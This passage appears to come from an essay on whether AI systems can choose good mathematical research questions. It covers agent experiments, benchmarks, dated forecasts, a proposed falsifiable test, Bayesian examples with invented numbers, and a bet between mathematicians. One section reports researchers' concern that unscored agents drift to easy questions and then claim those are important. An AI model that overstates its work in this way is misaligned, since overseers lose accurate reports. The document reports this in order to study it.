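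The Station's developers took 12 problems for that study from the catalog in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which describes what Google's AlphaEvolve found on a wide range of constructions. They also added two case studies. The agents obtained new results on five problems. One was to build small *Kakeya sets* in finite fields, which are sets of points that contain a complete line in every direction. AlphaEvolve had already found small improvements in dimensions 3, 4 and 5, and the agents found a new infinite family. They also improved a bound for a problem of Erdős, in which the numbers from 1 to 2n are split into two equal groups. The goal is to make the most common difference between a number in one group and a number in the other occur as rarely as possible.

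Another of the five results concerns the *kissing number* in 11 dimensions, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. The agents found new arrangements of 604 spheres, but this wasn't a new record. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that agents on an open platform had already raised the count from 594 to 604. The other two results were records for a version of the Kakeya needle problem and for a question about the signs of functions. In a case study, the agents also found new infinite families for certain Ramsey numbers.

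The agents had freedom in how they worked, and besides producing numerical results they wrote theorems explaining why their constructions succeed. But people had chosen the problems, and a program could score every attempt. Most of the results are better answers to posed problems. The infinite families extend those problems a little, so the work's grade is "a variation on a known problem".

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested six AI agents without giving them a score to improve. They gave the agents the main questions of three recent machine-learning papers, along with the models and software needed to study them, but withheld the findings and cut off internet access. One question was whether an AI system that has learned to play a box-pushing puzzle forms plans internally. Du and Chung had divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts,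 and they counted how many the agents rediscovered.

The researchers feared that agents without a score would drift to easy questions and then claim those questions were important, so they added two safeguards. A Supervisor agent holds each of the other agents to its own research proposal for a fixed period. Every 50 turns, the agents must also stop and consider whether a human researcher would find their direction worthwhile.

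| Task | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning in a game-playing system | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Hidden patterns in language models' output | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How networks store information over time | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |

The papers came from conferences in 2025 and 2026, so the models may have seen some of the findings in training. Memorization can't explain the whole result, though, because the two rival systems used some of the same models and did much worse. Without the two safeguards that make agents persist and reflect, the Station still recovered 57.9% on the first task, compared with 75.8% with them. Most of its lead therefore came from other features, perhaps from having several agents pursue different ideas at once.

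This qualifies Kirgis and colleagues' finding that their agents abandoned ambitious goals within ten hours. A rule against giving up can replace only some of the missing judgment. The agents rarely reached findings that required building on an earlier discovery, such as that the game-playing system plans both forward and backward. They did worst on the task that left them the most freedom. Du and Chung report that agents also spent a lot of effort on directions that human researchers find uninteresting, which they call "judgment misalignment".

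Two further tasks had no paper to rediscover, but some of the agents' findings closely matched results that researchers published after the models' training data ended. One task concerned *subliminal learning*, in which a language model picks up another's traits from seemingly unrelated data. The agents also proposed a new explanation of why this transfer sometimes fails. Matching later human work is a good sign, since IdeaTaste's proposals rarely did so, but people had picked both questions because they looked promising.

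### What people supplied in each case

| System | Fixed in advance | What judged the output | Highest step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AM | Starting concepts and 243 heuristics | The heuristics, then Lenat | None (rediscoveries) |
| Graffiti | Graphs, invariants, the form of an inequality | Stored graphs, then mathematicians | New conjecture, with some uptake |
| Ramanujan Machine | Constants and types of formula | Agreement to many digits, then mathematicians | New conjecture |
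| FERMAT | Starting concepts, 13 rules, a list of targets | The list | None (rediscoveries) |
| HypothesiX | The topic and the quantities to compare | Das | New definition, not yet taken up |
| Major-conjectures framework | Prompts and scoring criteria | GPT Pro and Lean | None (too vague to settle) |
| Station, mathematics | The problems and a score for each | The score | Variation on a known problem |
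| Station, open-ended tasks | The questions and the experimental setup | Published findings or expert reading | Outside mathematics, mostly rediscoveries |

Researchers have taken up more from Graffiti than from any of the other systems, though it is among the oldest and simplest. A Graffiti conjecture takes one line to state, and a graph theorist can start testing it immediately. Fajtlowicz also spent years showing the conjectures to people who might be interested. HypothesiX and the Station are too new for us to conclude much yet from their lack of uptake.

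A bigger limitation is that these experiments used models far weaker than the systems that answered hundreds of open problems in October 2026. FERMAT's measures came from GPT-4o-mini, and HypothesiX used GPT-5. The companies that own the stronger systems are best placed to know what questions those systems would produce if left alone.

### What the laboratories say about taste

When OpenAI announced its ten results in August 2026, one of its researchers, Noam Brown, said that "Astra isn't building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures," as quoted by Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Brown added that Astra had also failed on other major problems so far. An employee has little reason to play down his company's model, so the remark about conjectures deserves some weight. But he didn't say whether anyone had asked Astra for conjectures or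 trained it to produce them, and a model working on assigned problems has no occasion to pose its own. His remark about Astra's failures soon became dated, when OpenAI's next model answered a long list of open problems in October.

AI researchers use the word "taste" more broadly than mathematicians do, so statements about it need careful reading. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but it measures only the last two. A model receives a fixed problem in AI research and decides which experiments to run, while a separate agent writes the code. The model's score is how much less computing it needs than a human expert to reach the same result. The best experts needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. By this measure, the best models'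 advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The result weakens the idea that models lack all research judgment. In one experimental science, a model now seems to have reached expert level at deciding what to try next within a problem, which is close to what Gowers called a "nose". The result doesn't show whether the same model could have picked the eight problems in the test.

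An AI company may soon claim that its model can pick research problems. On 23 October, theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on Mathstodon, a social network for mathematicians, quoted an essay that said AI companies were trying to show "preliminary signs" of research taste in mathematics. The essay predicted OpenAI would say that an internal model called Bel, after working on one problem from a mathematician's research area, could find and exhaust all the related problems in that person's program.

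Three days later, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced results on the Kakeya conjecture, on a standard assumption about how long certain computations must take, and on the theory of the forces inside atomic nuclei. All three concern questions people had posed. OpenAI called the manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts to form groups to interpret them. The other items on OpenAI's publication list up to 6 November cover subjects such as laboratory biology, engineering and computer security. A demonstration like the one in the essay could have come later or through another channel.

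Such a program, if OpenAI presents one, would go well beyond Aletheia's single generalization, because the model would have to work out which problems belong together and might need new conjectures or definitions. But the program would still have begun with a person's question, so it would not count as AI-originated.

"Exhaust" is also an odd word for evidence of taste. A mathematician with good taste works on a few of the available problems and leaves the rest. A system that solves every problem near a starting point doesn't make that choice, and neither did OpenAI when it tried about 4,000 problems. The demonstration would be more convincing if the model had to rank the related problems before solving any, or if it left the mathematician's research program to pursue a question that specialists then preferred to their own.

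## Which observations would separate the forecasts

People who forecast that AI will soon originate research programs can mean very different things by "soon" and "originate". *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) offers a template for such claims: at some point, some AI tools will manage some research tasks in some fields, with some amount of supervision, expense, success and quality. Two people who replace "some" with different specifics can argue for a long time without disagreeing about any fact.

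The template has no blank for whether other mathematicians take up the result, so a forecast about research programs needs an extra blank for this. The values below make the forecast falsifiable.

| Blank | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Date | The end of 2028 |
| AI tools | Any system whose developer names the exact version |
| Expense | Any amount, if the developer reports it |
| Human supervision | People may name the field, but not a topic or a known problem, and may not pick among the outputs |
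| Task | Posing a question, with new definitions if it needs them |
| Field | Number theory or combinatorics |
| Success rate | At least three questions from a public list of no more than 100 |
| Quality | Precise enough to settle, and not already in the literature |
| Uptake (added) | Follow-up papers on each question from five unconnected groups |

A paper counts as a follow-up only if it proves, refutes or extends something about the question, because adding a citation takes almost no effort. Groups are unconnected if they share no authors or employer and take no money from the company that built the system.

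Two years is a short time for this test. Weil's conjectures would have failed it, and Graffiti's residue conjecture probably would have too, since its first two proofs came out three years apart. The test also requires less than a research program, so passing it would only be an early sign that programs are forming.

### What each account expects

| Observation | Strict reading | Extended reading | Taste account |
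| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI continues to solve posed problems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three AI-posed questions each draw five groups by the end of 2028 | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely |
| Specialists compare AI and human questions without knowing which are which | AI usually loses while checks on questions remain slow | AI wins about half the time within a few years | AI usually loses for much longer |
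| Provers get better, but nobody trains models on questions | Little change in the choice of questions | Some improvement, if skill carries over | Little change |
| Developers train a model on feedback about its questions | Steady improvement as reliable feedback grows | The same, with enough feedback available soon | Some improvement, then a plateau below specialists |

Braverman's view that people decide which mathematics matters has no column, because it is compatible with every entry.

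The strict reading and the taste account predict almost the same outcomes if nobody intervenes, but their predictions differ in the last row. Under the strict reading, AI chooses questions badly only because good scores are scarce, so supplying scores should fix the problem. If the taste account is right, models lack something that scores don't convey, and the improvement should stop early.

### An example with invented numbers

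Suppose that by the end of 2028, three AI-posed questions have each drawn follow-up papers from five unconnected groups, and that this outcome had an invented probability of 0.6 on the extended reading, 0.2 on the strict reading and 0.15 on the taste account. The probability is slightly higher on the strict reading than on the taste account because the strict reading allows for a developer finding a faster check.

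Start by treating the three accounts as equally probable. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability that the account gave to what happened, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The equal starting probabilities cancel, which leaves

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.15) ≈ 0.63

for the extended reading. The strict reading gets 0.21 and the taste account 0.16. If the questions don't draw that many groups, the probabilities to use are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.85, and the extended reading falls to

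0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8 + 0.85) ≈ 0.20,

with 0.39 for the strict reading and 0.41 for the taste account.

So the absence of AI-originated work by 2028 would count against the extended reading but would barely separate the other two, favoring the taste account over the strict reading by a factor of 0.85/0.8, or about 1.06. It would take 38 independent observations of the same strength to make the taste account ten times as probable as the strict reading. Each year without such work is therefore very weak evidence that taste is beyond machines, though it does count against the forecast that programs will come soon.

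A training experiment could separate the forecasts much better. In this example, the probability of steady improvement under feedback is 0.8 on the extended reading, 0.7 on the strict reading and 0.2 on the taste account, numbers that are also invented. The table shows what happens if researchers run the experiment after the 2028 deadline has passed without the uptake, assuming that on each account the result is independent of the missed deadline.

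| What researchers have seen | Extended reading | Strict reading | Taste account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Three questions taken up by 2028 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| No such uptake | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| No such uptake, then steady improvement under feedback | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| No such uptake, then a plateau | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.68 |

### Training a model on feedback about its questions

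A developer could run the experiment by training four copies of one model on 0, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 comparisons in which a mathematician chose the better of two questions. Each copy would then pose its own questions, and specialists who supplied none of the training data would judge them against new questions from people. If the specialists preferred the copies' questions 20%, 27%, 34% and 41% of the time, that would be steady improvement, with a similar gain for each tenfold increase in feedback. Rates of 20%, 27%, 29% and 29% would be a plateau.

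At ten minutes each, 100,000 comparisons would take about 17,000 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work for one person. A large AI company could pay for that, but it would probably have more trouble finding enough willing specialists.

A plateau would be ambiguous, because the strict reading also implies one if the feedback is poor, as it might be if the mathematicians disagree with one another. Researchers could check this by comparing how well the trained model predicts a new mathematician's preferences with how well one mathematician predicts another's. If the model predicts them just as well but still poses dull questions, noisy feedback is a poor explanation, because the model would have learned to recognize good questions but not to come up with them.

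Toby Ord's *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026) gives a reason to expect this pattern. The statements that fit on one line of a journal page outnumber the particles in the observable universe. A machine that needed only a microsecond to prove each true one would not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned out. Judging each question as it came up would also take far too long, so a system that poses good questions has to skip nearly all of the bad ones without generating them. This argument is strong against blind enumeration but weaker against language models, which already propose far better statements than random strings of symbols. The experiment would measure how much better they can get.

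Some versions of the taste account don't predict a plateau, because a model could learn as an apprentice does, through months of argument with the same mathematicians. Researchers could give one copy of a model only verdicts and another copy long exchanges with a research group, using the same number of mathematicians' hours for each. Improvement from verdicts alone would favor the verifiability account. If only the copy with long exchanges improved, apprenticeship would look important, and the gap could still close quickly.

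Tong and colleagues' work on citations is only a partial preview. Nobody has followed up the ideas their second model proposed, so the work doesn't show whether training improved that model's choice of questions.

### Sealed lists and old libraries

First Proof's organizers have no concrete proposal for testing how well AI makes conjectures. One workable design adapts their precautions. Each year, 50 specialists in a field and several AI systems would each submit a short list of questions. An independent group would rewrite all the questions in the same plain style, post them publicly with a date, and keep their sources secret. Specialists would rate the questions immediately. After two, five and ten years, other researchers would count the results each question had led to, and the group would then reveal the sources.

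The rewriting is necessary because style reveals AI authorship. Tao observes that human papers retain "natural friction", such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that shows readers where the author struggled, and that AI polishing can remove it. An editor who removes these traces to hide a question's origin may also remove a hint that would have helped someone take up the question. This would affect human questions more, so the design would slightly favor AI.

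The early ratings would show within months whether AI can propose questions that specialists like. The later counts would show whether researchers take those questions up. Comparing the two would also show how well specialists predict which questions will be fruitful, which nobody seems to have measured for open questions in this way. If their ratings predicted almost nothing, falling short of human taste would handicap AI much less than the taste account assumes.

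A test on past mathematics would avoid the wait. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asks how quickly an AI that had seen only text from before 1700 could figure out general relativity. He means this as a measure of general ability, but the same idea works for choosing research questions. A developer could train a model only on text written up to 1948 and ask it what number theorists should work on. If it proposed something like Weil's conjectures, which were published in 1949, it couldn't have remembered them from its training data.

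Failure would be weaker evidence, because the surviving text from before 1949 is a small fraction of what current models learn from, so the resulting model would be weak. Scoring is also difficult. In the same discussion, Patel takes up Cindy Wu's objection that somebody has to define a metric before anyone can improve on it. The target is known for general relativity, but if the model proposed a question that nobody asked in 1949, mathematicians would have to decide without guidance from the historical record whether it was a bad question or a missed opportunity.

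### What could mislead us

A person might have supplied the question without anyone else knowing. As a rough measure of how much a prompt can give away, Ord notes that a yes-or-no question contains all the information in the theorem that answers it except one bit, the answer. If the theorem takes 300 bits to write down, whoever asked the question supplied 299 of them. Bits measure length, not difficulty, so the proof may still be hard. But a claim that an AI proposed a conjecture means little without the prompt. The person who prompted HypothesiX, for example, had supplied much of its conjecture about twin primes. Publishing every prompt and output would help, including the outputs that people looked at and ignored.

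If a company announces results selectively, luck alone can produce an apparent success. Suppose each AI-posed question has a 0.5% chance of drawing five groups regardless of its quality, perhaps because it happens to suit several people's current projects. A company that posts 1,000 questions has an 88% chance of at least three successes. With 100 questions, the chance is 1.4%, so the claim about 2028 limits the length of the list. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Henry Wilton writes that any serious scientific discussion of OpenAI's October results requires information about selection methods and failure rates. Discussion of AI-posed questions requires the same information.

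Mathematicians may also take up a question because an AI system asked it. OpenAI's October results attracted a kind of attention that a graduate student's preprint rarely gets. Xiaolei Wu, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, woke up on a national holiday in China to many messages containing the same PDF. Other mathematicians might avoid AI questions for reasons equally unrelated to the questions' merit. Keeping the questions' origins secret deals with both problems, although a company that wants publicity has little reason to do so.

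Fast solvers complicate any count of follow-up papers. AI systems could explore in weeks what used to take people years, so mathematicians could recognize a fruitful question sooner. According to a section heading in Patel's interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes the mathematics videos 3Blue1Brown, the verification loop on conceptual breakthroughs "can be a century long". Faster proofs might shorten it. But five unconnected groups could also give a question to the same model and publish five versions of one idea. Tao's rule of thumb is that authors shouldn't publish a result if they can't give a clear, expert-level talk on it. Counting only papers that meet this standard would exclude some of the duplicates and bring the measure closer to human uptake.

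A fast solver could also make a good question less fruitful by answering it too soon. If a machine had settled Weil's conjectures in 1950 with an unreadable proof, mathematicians might have moved on without developing étale cohomology, and a later count of the work that followed from them would have made the conjectures look like poor questions. A fast solver could answer human questions too soon as well, so researchers should compare AI questions with human ones from the same year rather than with Weil's.

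Faster verdicts would also make the two readings of the verifiability account harder to tell apart. If solvers cut the wait for a verdict from years to weeks, Wei's law alone would predict that models learn to choose questions well, which the extended reading also predicts. Someone who saw AI-originated programs in 2028 would then need to know how the systems had learned before deciding which assumption was right.

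### Forecasts with dates

Most of the dated forecasts from November 2026 are about AI in general. Patel wrote on 13 November that AI as good as the best humans at AI research was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. He expects AI to match or surpass the best experts in every field by 2030. On 27 November he published a conversation, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, with Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. They discussed a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research so much that AI soon surpasses every human expert. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance of happening within three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo put the probability above 50%. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, according to Patel's summary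 in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

These forecasts cover the choice of mathematical questions only indirectly, in that an AI better than every expert at everything would also be better at choosing what to study. But AI could originate a research program long before it reached that level, so a median forecast of 2040 for full automation is compatible with AI originating research programs in 2028.

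Patel argues that his forecast doesn't depend on AI's ability to ask powerful questions. He grants Ord's point that there is very little evidence of this ability, but replies that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward, without it. In his view, AI companies mainly want to know whether a new recipe trains better models, so settling thousands of small questions is worth far more to them than to mathematicians. If he is right, AI research could speed up enormously while the choice of mathematical questions lagged behind. His forecast for "every field" would then require the faster AI research to close that gap by 2030, since he doesn't give a separate date for mathematics.

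The people who discuss mathematical questions most directly give no dates. In Epoch AI's *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?*, the number theorist Ken Ono says that mathematicians will never be obsolete because AI doesn't know how to generate good questions, and we will always need people who do. This is the clearest forecast of a lasting gap by a named mathematician in this debate. But Ono gave the undated interview while helping to write problems for FrontierMath's hardest tier, so he was judging much weaker models than today's. Ord, writing in August 2026, comes close to the strict reading when he says that there is no good benchmark for asking questions and therefore no good training signal, but he allows that AI may come for this work too, and "very swiftly". Litt, who thinks AI may still be weaker than people at asking questions, wrote in September that he expected AI's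 rapid progress on open problems to last another year.

AI has often solved posed problems sooner than people recently expected. In *Beyond the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) looks back at a scenario he had sketched in April, in which an AI company produced a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis a year later; it actually took seven months. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Scott Aaronson recalls someone asking at a dinner whether such a proof was still several years off. Aaronson advised against being sure, and read about the proof the next morning. On the strict reading, solving was always going to come before choosing questions, so its early arrival is weak evidence about how long choosing will take.

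### The wager between Litt and Besiroglu

In March 2025 Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that AI would not be writing papers of the highest quality by 2030. Besiroglu gives the terms on his prediction-market page, *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (2025). He wins if, by March 2030, the best models can produce number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 by the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top mathematics journals. The models must work without detailed mathematical guidance and use at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt will judge the outcome.

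According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt agreed to pay $750 if he lost. Those odds are fair if AI has a 25% chance of succeeding, so Litt was implicitly putting the chance at 25% or lower. By February 2026 he expected to lose, according to a post of his quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He conceded in early August, soon after OpenAI announced its ten results and more than three years before the deadline.

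The concession was a forecast, since Litt told Be Giant that AI had not yet met the terms but that he expected it to do so very soon. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't clearly meet them either, because Alpöge guided the search and the terms require the AI to work on its own.

The wager does not require an AI system to choose a good question. One trader on Besiroglu's page pointed out that disproving an existing conjecture could be enough for an *Annals* paper. In his February post, Litt listed making an interesting new definition and asking the right question as separate abilities that a model might or might not have. He had already described the wager on the market page as an imperfect proxy for what he and Besiroglu were really discussing.

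Anyone who bets on research programs could run into a similar problem. Litt told Be Giant he had wrongly imagined that a system able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them. The models' best work covered "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do. Likewise, if AI poses three successful questions in combinatorics by 2028, that might show it can start research programs in that field, where a question often takes one line to state, but leave its ability in geometry unknown.
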